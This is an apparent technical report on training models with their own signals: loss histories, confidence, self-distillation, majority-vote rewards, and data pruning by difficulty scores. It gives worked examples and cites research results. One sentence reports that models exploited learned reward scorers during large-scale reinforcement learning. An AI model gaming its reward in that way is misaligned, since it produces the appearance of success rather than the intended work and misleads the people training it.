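# Training a model on its own loss history, confidence and internal representations: methods and failure modes

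## What does it mean to train a model on its own signals?

Training a model on its own signals means using by-products of its training to guide that training. These by-products include a record of the model's error on each example, saved copies of its weights from earlier in the run, a measure of its confidence in each answer, and the internal activations behind those answers. They can determine which examples come next, supply the answers the model is trained to imitate, or supply the score it is trained to increase.

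*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the current interest in this kind of training: expert-written data is expensive and hard to scale, and human feedback may add little information once a model approaches human ability in a field. The worry is that a model's signals also reflect its mistakes, so training on those signals may reinforce them.

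### Loss, confidence and the gradient step

A classifier that sorts photographs into cats, foxes, dogs and rabbits computes four raw scores for each photograph, such as 3.6, 2.3, 1.1 and 0. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all four. This gives 0.72, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02, the probabilities in an example from *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). A language model does the same with tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of animals. After "The capital of France is", it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

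The loss is the number that training is meant to lower. For a classifier or a language model, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label or token. If a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.72 for "cat" and 0.02 for "rabbit", the loss is −ln 0.72, or 0.33, when the photograph shows a cat and −ln 0.02, or 3.91, when it shows a rabbit.

Training lowers the loss in gradient steps. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight in the network changes, and a step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With softmax, the slope of the loss for each class score is the predicted probability minus the target probability. If the model gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.72 for "cat" and 0.20 for "fox", the slopes are 0.72 − 1 = −0.28 for "cat" and 0.20 − 0 = +0.20 for "fox". A step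 of size 1 applied directly to the scores would raise the probability of "cat" from 0.72 to 0.80 and cut the loss to 0.22. Real steps change the weights, which all examples share, so a step taken for one photograph also shifts the predictions for others.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model for 10,400 steps. They saved a new checkpoint every 400 steps and penalised the model for drifting from the latest one.

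Confidence is the probability the model gives an answer, and the classifier's confidence in "cat" is 0.72 even if the animal is a fox. The probability of a longer text is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer of twenty tokens at 0.95 each has probability 0.36. Entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the options, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0.81 in the example, compared with 1.39 for an even spread over four classes and 0 for complete certainty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q is from another distribution p by summing p ln(p/q). It is 0 when the two are identical, and 0.58 when p is the classifier's prediction and q is an even spread.

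A representation is the vector of internal activations a model computes for an input. In a toy network with three activations, a cat photograph might give (0.8, 0.1, −0.3), a fox (0.7, 0.2, −0.3) and a truck (−0.5, 0.9, 0.4). Similar inputs tend to have similar representations, so some methods use the distances between representations as a training signal.

### Teachers, students and checkable problems

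In distillation, one model (the student) learns to match the outputs of another (the teacher). The usual loss, as Fang and colleagues set it out, is the ordinary loss on the true label plus a weight λ times the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the label. For example, if the teacher assigns 0.72 to "cat" and 0.20 to "fox", the student also learns that this cat looks rather like a fox.

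In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer, called a rollout, and receives a reward for it instead of imitating an existing text. When answers can be checked, a simple rule can set the reward. Guo and colleagues compared the model's final answers to maths problems with the known ones, and ran its code against test cases. At each training step, they sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

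Their method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second large network to estimate how well the model ought to do. GRPO uses the average reward of several rollouts for the same problem instead. Each rollout gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, a pass rate of 0.25. The standard deviation of the rewards is then 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The gradient step makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that, before the division by the standard deviation, the variance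 of the advantages is p(1 − p) at pass rate p. This variance peaks at 0.25 when half the attempts succeed and drops to 0.09 when nine in ten do.

### Three uses for a signal

A model's own signals can be used to choose its training data. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses the model's pass rate on a problem to decide whether to generate more rollouts for it. It does this because the advantages are zero when all G rollouts in a group receive the same reward, which happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G for a pass rate of p. With eight rollouts, that probability is 43% for a problem the model solves nine times in ten and under 1% for one it solves half the time. Data pruning, which discards part of the training set before training on the rest, can use each example's loss history for a similar purpose.

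A model's own signal can also serve as its training target. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy or earlier version of the student. The target for each photograph might be the probabilities the student predicted on the previous pass through the data, or the probabilities predicted by a network whose weights are an average of the student's past weights.

The model's own signals can also supply the reward. In majority voting, the model answers a maths problem 16 times, and the training program treats the most frequent final answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to every rollout that reached it. Other methods reward the model's confidence directly.

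Training a model on its own loss history, confidence or internal representations creates a feedback loop. The model produces a signal, the signal changes the weights, and the changed model produces the next signal. The model's errors in one round can therefore influence what it learns in the next.

### Why the loop can cancel noise or amplify an error

Training a model to match its own current predictions exactly leaves it unchanged. If the target for the photograph is the model's current prediction, the slope for "cat" is 0.72 − 0.72 = 0, and the other slopes are also zero. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) give the general form in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. When a successor R is trained on samples from a model Q, its expected loss is the entropy of Q plus the KL divergence from Q to R. Only the divergence depends on R,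 and it reaches its minimum, zero, when R equals Q. Any gain or harm must therefore come from something that makes the signal differ from the model's current output, such as rounding, averaging, sampling or outside information.

Rounding is the simplest. Replace the four probabilities with the single label "cat", and the model takes the very step worked out above, from 0.72 to 0.80, whether or not the animal is a cat. Next time round it is surer of the same answer. Majority voting rounds in this way too, and He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what follows for a single problem. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind described above; the unsupervised sort does without true answers.) Let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Full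 optimisation against that majority would turn p into

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% probability goes to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If it is right, accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 93%. If it is wrong and the right answer started at 30%, accuracy falls to about 3.5%. He et al. call this shift of probability towards the answers a model already prefers sharpening.

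Averaging can help the model. Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, showed that self-distillation in a simplified classifier amounts to averaging labels among examples with similar features. If a cat photograph is mislabelled "dog", the labels of the many correctly labelled cats outweigh its own. A few rounds of self-distillation reduce label noise this way, but too many blur the classes together and reduce performance.

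How much averaging helps depends on what the errors have in common. Condorcet's jury theorem says that, as independent votes are added on a yes-or-no question, the majority converges on the right answer if each vote is right more than half the time, and on the wrong answer if each is right less than half the time. According to *Odds Law* (2026), if each vote is right with probability p > ½, the majority of n votes is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). At p = 0.6, 201 votes bring this below 2%. With many possible answers, each vote only needs to be more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer.

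*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports figures for both cases, from voting without any training. The language model GPT-OSS-120B judged coding work against a list of yes-or-no criteria. On the 80.2% of criteria where a single judgement was usually right, a majority vote of seven judgements was right 99.6% of the time. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven and zero with nine. Accuracy with nine votes had to be zero because the same nine judgements were used to sort the criteria into the two groups, and this sorting probably also makes the rest of the fall steeper.

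Training differs from voting on one question because all the problems update the same weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this makes a single problem the wrong unit of analysis. GRPO adds up the gradients of a whole batch before it takes a step, and they found that at practical batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly when many of them push the weights in the same direction. The sum of errors in unrelated directions grows with the square root of the batch size, so going from one problem to a hundred multiplies it by 10. The correct gradients share a direction, so their sum grows nearly in proportion to the batch size once the batch has more than a few dozen problems.

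In a test of this, flipping up to 30% of the true rewards at random shortened the update but left its direction intact. Flipping the same share systematically, by choosing the longest correct and shortest incorrect rollouts, destroyed the direction. On five models, errors from majority voting resembled the random flips. These results are considerably more hopeful than the single-problem formula, but the model trained on true answers still finished ahead on held-out problems, even though the update directions matched at each checkpoint examined.

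### Anchored and unanchored signals

This report calls signals anchored if they still contain information from outside the model, and unanchored otherwise. He and colleagues distinguish external from intrinsic rewards in nearly the same way. Zenil and colleagues use the term grounding, and call a loop epistemically closed to the extent that its targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models with no independent check on correctness.

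| Signal | What comes from outside | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a labelled example, now or over time | The true label | Anchored |
| Loss on the next token of a human-written text | The text | Anchored |
| Pass rate set by a checker | The checker's verdicts | Anchored |
| Confidence or entropy | Nothing beyond the input | Unanchored |
| Agreement among the model's rollouts | Nothing beyond the input | Unanchored |
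| An earlier checkpoint's prediction | Nothing new beyond the input | Unanchored |
| The model's own representation | Nothing beyond the input | Unanchored |

The word "self" doesn't reliably indicate that a method trains a model only on its own signals. Yang and colleagues count a method as self-improvement if it runs without continuous human supervision, even when it relies on an outside verifier. Zenil and colleagues point out that a chess program that generates all its own games is also anchored to an outside signal, because the rules of chess determine who won.

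A method can be anchored in one part and unanchored in another. If a training program picks examples by the model's confidence but trains on their true labels, its selector is unanchored and its target is anchored. Poor selection can waste computation or leave out parts of the data, but it does not by itself teach the model false answers. Using confidence as the reward can, because true labels play no part in the reward. Self-distillation falls between these cases when its loss includes a term for the true labels, though Fang and colleagues warn that the circular dependence between student and teacher can still recycle early mistakes and reinforce overconfidence. Pseudo-labels are labels that the model produces and training treats as true. Researchers call overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019)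 reduced it by keeping a minimum number of truly labelled examples in every batch.

An anchor can be faulty. Human labels contain errors, and a separate model trained to score answers makes the same kinds of mistakes across problems. Guo and colleagues did not use learned scorers in their reasoning training because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning.

An unanchored signal can still be useful. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a model can't gain information about the world by reprocessing what it already holds, but reprocessing can make that information easier to use. For example, if a model's most common answer is right but appears in only 40% of rollouts, training the model to give that answer more often can make it far more accurate without teaching it any new facts.

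Even a little outside information in each round can have a large effect over many rounds. Zenil and colleagues consider an idealised loop, free of sampling noise, in which each new model combines a share α of some outside distribution with a share 1 − α of the current model. The gap between the model and the outside distribution is multiplied by 1 − α each round, so with α = 0.1 about 35% of it remains after ten rounds. The gap still closes completely if the share shrinks towards zero, provided the sum of the shares grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, whereas shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on do not and permanently leave half of the gap.

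## What can the loss history of a training example reveal?

The loss on a labelled example is anchored by a label that comes from outside the model. Ordinary training computes a new loss for each example in every epoch (one full pass through the data), and storing these values adds almost no overhead. The sequence shows which examples a network classifies correctly from the start, which ones keep flipping between right and wrong, and which ones it gets wrong for most of the run before fitting them. Many mislabelled examples fall into the last group, so researchers use loss histories to clean datasets as well as to prune them.

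### Five scores for three photographs

Suppose a network is learning to tell cats from dogs. Over five epochs it gives these probabilities to the label attached to each of three photographs:

| Photograph | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Ambiguous | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Mislabelled | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

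The simplest score counts forgetting events. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) defines a forgetting event as a change from a correct classification to a wrong one between two presentations of the same example. With two classes, a probability above 0.5 means a correct classification, so the counts here are 0, 1 and 0, and the mislabelled photograph gets the same count as the easy one.

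Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use two averages instead. If p_e is the probability of the given label after epoch e, and there are E epochs, then

mean confidence μ = (1/E) Σ p_e

variability σ = √[(1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)²]

Plotting confidence against variability gives a map of the dataset. Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy to learn", those with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous".

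*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the area under the margin (AUM) using the raw class scores that go into the softmax. The margin is the score of the given label minus the highest score of any other class, and AUM is the average margin over the epochs. A negative AUM means that, on average, some other class scored higher than the given label. With two classes, the margin is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the softmax probability of the given label.

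The last two scores come from *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) and describe a single moment in training. GraNd is the length of the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the weights, averaged over networks with different random starting weights. The paper shows that dropping an example from a training step can change the rate of decrease of any other example's loss by at most a constant times this length. An example with a small gradient therefore has little influence at that step, but one with a large gradient may also have little influence, because large gradients can cancel.

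EL2N approximates GraNd and takes less compute. The gradient is a sum over classes of each class's score gradient, multiplied by the predicted probability minus the target probability. If the score gradients are roughly perpendicular and equally long, the length of the gradient is roughly proportional to the length of the vector of these differences. EL2N is the length of that vector, again averaged over networks. With two classes and one network, it equals √2 × (1 − p). GraNd also depends on the weights, so the probabilities alone do not determine it.

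| Score | Easy | Ambiguous | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean confidence | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Variability | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| AUM | 2.90 | 0.35 | −1.12 |
| EL2N after epoch 1 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| EL2N after epoch 5 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Loss after epoch 5 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

Mean confidence and AUM put the photographs in the expected order. The other scores depend heavily on when the recording stops. By epoch 5 the network has fitted the wrong label, so both the current loss and EL2N rank the ambiguous photograph as worse than the mislabelled one. Variability groups the mislabelled photograph with the ambiguous ones because the recording includes the jump from 0.30 to 0.80. Over the first four epochs, the mislabelled photograph's variability is only 0.08, the lowest of the three, which would put it in the hard-to-learn corner of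 the map.

The forgetting count is the measure most sensitive to when training stops. Toneva and colleagues treat an example that the network never learns as forgotten infinitely often, so after four epochs the mislabelled photograph ranks as the most forgotten. After five, the network has learnt it and not yet forgotten it, so it ties with the easiest examples. Longer runs remove much of this problem. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the most forgotten examples over the full run were those with changed labels. The network either forgot each of these at least once or never learnt it.

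### Why wrong labels come late

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise and found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), this happens because gradients from examples of the same class reinforce one another, while those from wrongly labelled examples are inconsistent and partly cancel early in training.

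A ten-class dataset might contain 1,000 photographs of birds, with 910 labelled "bird" and 10 labelled as each of the other nine classes. If the network starts by giving every class a probability of 0.1 and has so far learned only features common to all birds, any change in those features moves the scores of all 1,000 photographs together. The ten photographs labelled "dog" each push the dog score up with a slope of 0.9, and the other 990 each push it down with a slope of 0.1. The total upward push is 9 and the total downward push is 99, so the dog score falls even for the ten birds labelled "dog".

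The pushes balance when the network gives every bird a probability of 0.91 for "bird" and 0.01 for each other class. The loss is then 0.09 on a correctly labelled bird and 4.6 on a mislabelled one. After that, the network can reduce the loss only by fitting details peculiar to single photographs, which is how it memorises the wrong labels. In a real network the two phases overlap.

Theory supports this order in at least one simple case. According to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), deep linear models (networks without nonlinear steps between the layers) trained on squared error learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and memorise noise late.

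Pleiss and colleagues use the gap between the phases by recording margins only until the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps). This cut usually comes about halfway through training, and the network then starts to converge and memorises difficult examples. They also need to average the margins over epochs, because in their plots the margins of a clean image and a mislabelled one crossed several times during training, but the running averages separated after the first few epochs.

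Swayamdipta and colleagues tested how well mean confidence finds wrong labels in text. They flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 fill-in-the-blank puzzles, and retrained the language model RoBERTa-large. A simple classifier that used only mean confidence then separated flipped from unflipped examples without error, while one that used only variability did much worse. This was an undemanding test because they flipped only the labels of easy examples. Their check on real errors in SNLI, a collection of about 500,000 sentence pairs, is more informative. The same method flagged about 15,000 examples there. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs without seeing the original labels, and judged 76% of the flagged ones wrong or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones.

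### Rare examples and shared mistakes

A correctly labelled example can also have a suspicious loss history. A photograph of an unusual bird shares few features with the other birds, so the network may have to memorise it much as it would a wrong label. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) mixed handwritten digits with the more complex CIFAR-10 images and gave 10% of each a wrong label. The network learnt a large share of the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images no sooner than the mislabelled ones.

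Their remedy is to measure how quickly a network forgets each example. They train the network on half of the data until it predicts every example's given label, then continue training on only the other half. For each example in the first half, they record the epoch after which the network never predicts that label again. It forgets mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones slowly and complex ones hardly at all. The likely reason is that the second half contains many ordinary birds that contradict the memorised label of a bird mislabelled "dog", but few images that contradict the label of an unusual bird.

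On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, this forgetting time reached an AUC of 0.94, meaning that it ranked a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one 94% of the time. Scores based on ordinary training had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.90. The method also works on text. In a sentiment dataset, the ten early-forgotten sentences listed in the paper all had wrong labels, including "Lacks depth", which was marked as positive.

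Early forgetting doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes and found that the first examples it forgot included horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds. The labels were right, but the network was relying on the background. Deleting those images as errors would remove the examples that count against this shortcut.

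The opposite failure occurs when many labels are wrong in the same way. If 400 of the 1,000 birds are labeled "dog" and the rest are labeled correctly, the prediction based on features common to all birds settles at 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog". The loss is 0.51 on a correct example and 0.92 on a wrong one, a much smaller gap than before. The network learns to call this kind of bird a dog early in training because the error is now a shared pattern.

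This undermines how Pleiss and colleagues decide which AUM values are too low. Zero would be a poor cut-off because on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM when 40% of all labels were wrong. They therefore move a random sample of the training images into an invented extra class. Every label in that class is wrong, so its AUM values show how memorised examples score on this dataset, and they use the 99th percentile of those values as the cut-off. They then repeat the training with a different sample in the extra class, to check the images that were moved in the first run.

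With random errors, precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels flagged) were consistently at or above 90% at high noise levels. When Pleiss and colleagues instead mislabelled examples from each class as one fixed neighbouring class, the method still worked at 20% noise, but recall fell at 30% and 40%. The invented class has no pattern, so its margins are lower than those of systematic mistakes, and the method fails to flag those mistakes. Wilson and colleagues saw a similar contrast between random and systematic reward errors in reinforcement learning.

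### How far the scores can be trusted

Two training runs on the same data differ because the random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Toneva and colleagues counted how often each CIFAR-10 example was forgotten during training and found an average correlation of 0.89 between seeds. The correlation was 0.98 when they compared total counts from two sets of five seeds. On WinoGrande, mean confidence and variability had average correlations of 0.75 or higher between seeds.

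Gradient scores from a single network early in training are much noisier. Paul and colleagues measured GraNd before any training, and found that one network's ranking had a correlation of about 0.75 with the average of ten. That average includes the single network, which raises the correlation. If each network adds independent noise of the same size, the correlation between two single networks would be only about 0.5. EL2N scores after ten epochs also needed averaging, and Paul and colleagues found that 10 to 20 runs were enough.

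In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 40 times and compared each example's difficulty scores, averaged over different sets of five runs. Between two such averages, the median example's rank changed by 1,500 to 5,000 places, or 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score. When they split the data into an easy half and a hard half, the two averages put 5% to 20% of the examples in different halves. Scores generally varied most for hard examples, which are the ones that someone looking for wrong labels cares about. A score can therefore be good enough for dividing up a dataset and still be weak evidence that a particular label is wrong.

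Different architectures can largely agree on which examples are easy or hard while disagreeing about many individual ones. Pleiss and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 for AUM across networks of various designs, and Paul and colleagues used EL2N scores from one architecture to choose training data for another with no loss of accuracy. Kwok and colleagues found that changing the architecture significantly shifted the difficulty of many examples, and that the scores of eight well-chosen images were enough to tell which of two families of network had produced them. These findings are compatible because a correlation over 50,000 examples mostly reflects the broad order from easy to hard, which leaves room for many individual examples to move.

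It also matters when these scores are measured. In a run of 200 epochs, the ranking of examples by forgetting was reasonably close to the final ranking after 25 epochs and very stable after 75. EL2N becomes useful for choosing data after only a few epochs. GraNd is of little use before training starts, because the untrained weights contain no information about the labels, so a wrong label doesn't yet conflict with anything the model has learned. The original version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* reported that GraNd worked even at that point, but Andreas Kirsch traced this result to a software bug and the authors corrected the paper.

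### Loss histories of single tokens

In a language model, every token of a text has its own loss history. The average loss over many tokens falls smoothly, roughly as a power law. After T training steps, it is about k·T^(−α) + E, where k, α and E are constants. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* that the loss on a typical token instead stays on a high plateau, drops over a fairly short stretch of training and settles on a lower plateau.

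To measure this, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's losses:

loss at step a ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), Δ is the size of the drop, λ its steepness and τ its midpoint, called the learning time. A token with a final loss of 1, Δ = 5, τ = 20,000 and λ = 0.001 has a loss of 5.4 at step 18,000, 3.5 at step 20,000 and 1.6 at step 22,000. The fitted curve can also rise, as the loss does when a model forgets.

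In the main run, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. When they aligned the tokens' drops in loss at their midpoints, the average shape was nearly the same for tokens learnt early and late. The learning times followed an approximate power law, with many tokens learnt early and progressively fewer later. Replacing every token's drop with one shared shape still reproduced the rate at which the average loss fell. The same held across 50 runs with different amounts of data and 60 with different model sizes. In those runs, τ is the amount of data or the model size at which a token becomes predictable.

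The match is close partly because the learning times come from the same losses whose average they reconstruct. It is still informative because it shows that the differences in shape hardly matter. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports similar steps in a setting with a known structure. A transformer trained on an artificial grammar with nested rules passed through a series of loss plateaus as it learnt successively deeper levels of rules. The amount of data needed to learn a level grows exponentially with its depth.

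Wang and colleagues measured the main run's losses on held-out text, so the model could not lower them by memorising the passages, as it could with the mislabelled photograph. The tokens whose loss dropped late were mostly harder to predict. The model learnt frequent tokens before rare ones, tokens predictable from a few preceding words before tokens that need a long context, and the text of books and web pages before reasoning and code.

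Learning times can also guide the choice of training data. Wang and colleagues trained a reference model with 290 million parameters and estimated the learning times of a billion tokens. They then ranked text samples by the share of their tokens that the model had learnt between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Restarting from step 2,000 with more high-ranking samples and fewer low-ranking ones made the validation loss fall 11% faster. In a second experiment, they extrapolated each sample's loss curve and kept shifting the mixture towards the samples with the largest predicted improvement. Over a run of 5 billion tokens, this gave a speed-up of about 1.12 times.

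Arithmetic problems with one-token answers allowed more precise tests. When researchers changed the mix of easy and hard problems, the model learnt held-out problems in much the same order (a correlation of 0.87), though the order was less consistent for those learnt late. They then restarted training at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000, each time moving 10 percentage points of the sampling probability from problems learnt long before to problems the reference run had learnt soon after that step. The model reached its target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast. The useful problems changed as training went on, and problems the model was still far from learning contributed almost nothing. Giving these problems random wrong answers, in 5% of the data, barely affected the validation loss over the next 10,000 steps. Doing the same to problems the model had already learnt made it forget them.

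The gains on ordinary text are far smaller, probably because a passage mixes tokens with very different learning times, so showing it more often also repeats what the model already knows. The speed-ups also exclude the compute used for the reference run and the curve fitting. Wang and colleagues suggest spreading that compute over repeated runs on the same data.

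## Does pruning data by training history beat choosing at random?

Data pruning can use scores computed from loss histories to rank examples from easy to hard and decide which to discard. The baseline is random selection, which requires no scoring and roughly preserves the mix of the original data. Keeping the hardest examples can beat random selection when the dataset is large and much of it is kept, but tends to do worse, sometimes much worse, when less than about 30% is kept. In language-model fine-tuning, random selection is hard to beat at almost any size.

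### The early promise

Paul and colleagues kept the half of CIFAR-10 with the highest EL2N scores, trained new networks on it and lost no test accuracy. On CIFAR-100 they could discard a quarter of the images without losing accuracy. Leaving out a few of the very highest-scoring images improved accuracy, and the gain was larger when some labels were corrupted, presumably because mislabeled images tend to get the highest scores. A replication, *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023), confirmed their results overall.

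This raised hopes that pruning could reduce the amount of data needed to improve a model. Test error usually falls as a power of the dataset size, so cutting it from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) worked out when selecting examples could beat this power law. They studied the perceptron, a classifier that draws a single straight boundary between two classes. In their model, a teacher perceptron with weights T gives each random input x a label y, the sign of T·x. A second perceptron with weights J, trained only briefly, gives each example a margin y(J·x). A small margin means the example lies near the boundary and is hard. A new perceptron then trains on only the fraction f of examples with the smallest margins.

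With n randomly chosen examples, the error is proportional to 1/n. Most new examples fall far from the decision boundary, where the classifier is already right, so each one adds less information than the last. Examples near the boundary remain informative, so if only those are kept, the error can fall exponentially with the number kept. This requires keeping a smaller fraction of the dataset as it grows. If the fraction stays fixed, the error falls exponentially at first and then only in proportion to 1/n.

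The theory also predicts that the best examples to keep depend on how much data there is. Hard examples are best when data is plentiful, because they settle the fine details of the boundary. When data is scarce, the classifier hasn't yet learned roughly where the boundary is, so easy examples are best. A network trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 showed the same switch.

The gain from pruning depends on the quality of the score. If the briefly trained perceptron's weights are 10° away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further gain. At 20°, the limit is 46%.

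In experiments on CIFAR-10, house-number images and ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), Sorscher and colleagues saw error fall faster than a power law as they pruned larger datasets more heavily. But when they compared ten scores on ImageNet, only a few matched full-data accuracy with about 80% of the images, though most beat random selection. The curves also show error against only the number of images kept, but someone still has to collect and score the discarded images, and most of the scores require labels for them too.

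### Why keeping the hardest examples fails at small sizes

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by score is generally unsuitable when 30% or less of the data remains, and so can't beat the power law there. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, show how abrupt the failure can be. These are their test accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for different shares of the data kept:

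| Images kept | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.3 | 93.4 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Most often forgotten | 95.4 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| Least often forgotten | 91.5 | 88.5 | 85.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| Equal numbers from each score band | 95.2 | 95.1 | 90.8 | 81.8 | 59.4 |
| The same, after removing the hardest | 95.4 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 90.9 | 85.7 |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to poor coverage. Easy images tend to lie in crowded regions of the data, where many pictures look alike. Discarding all of them leaves ordinary test images without a similar training image. They measured the distance from each test image to the nearest kept image, using the activations of a network trained on the full dataset. With 70% of the data kept, the average distance was 0.496 for random selection and 0.492 for the most forgotten images. With 10% kept, the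 averages were 0.589 and 0.631, respectively. They also proved that, under some smoothness assumptions, a bound on the loss grows with the distance needed to cover a given share of the data.

But distance can't be the whole explanation. The most forgotten 20% of the images cover the test set slightly better than a random 10% does (a distance of 0.580 against 0.589), yet training on them gives 63% accuracy, compared with 79% for the random 10%. A subset of hard images also contains a larger share of wrong labels and few clear examples of each class. Training on the easiest 10% gives slightly higher accuracy than training on a random 10%, as the rule for scarce data predicts.

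The remedy in the last row of the table has three steps:

1. Discard a share of the hardest images, to remove wrong labels and leave more room for ordinary ones.
2. Divide the remaining range of scores into 50 bands of equal width.
3. Draw the same number of images at random from each band, and share out the unused quota of any band that has too few.

Both parts matter. With 10% of the data kept, taking equal numbers from each band still does much worse than random selection unless the hardest images are discarded first. The best share of the dataset to discard as too hard was zero when at least half the data was kept and 30% when a tenth was kept. Zheng and colleagues found these values by trial and error, which took extra compute. They also trained on every subset for the same 40,000 steps, so even the smallest subsets saved no training compute. With 5,000 images and batches of 256, the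 network saw each image about 2,000 times.

### Classes and rare groups

Average accuracy can stay high after pruning while accuracy on some classes falls sharply. A single cut-off for the whole dataset removes many images from classes that are easy for the network and few from those that are hard. On ImageNet, every score that Sorscher and colleagues tried made class imbalance worse, and accuracy fell, so they partly balanced the classes in all their ImageNet experiments. A preliminary check found no substantial differences in how pruning affected individual classes.

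*DRoP* (2024) reports that one pruning method had superior average accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but extremely low accuracy on its worst class. Randomly choosing which images to keep within each class, with larger quotas for classes with higher error, could give better worst-class accuracy than methods that rank individual images.

Class quotas don't protect rare groups within a class. For the network that tells horses from aeroplanes by the background, horses against the sky are hard examples. Keeping hard examples therefore preserves the images where the background is misleading, while keeping easy ones removes them. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) notes that methods for finding minority groups rely on the same loss and error signals as some pruning methods. It also cites an earlier hint that pruning by EL2N might reduce bias.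 By the same reasoning, discarding the hardest images to get rid of wrong labels may also remove images from a rare group.

### Choosing by the whole loss curve

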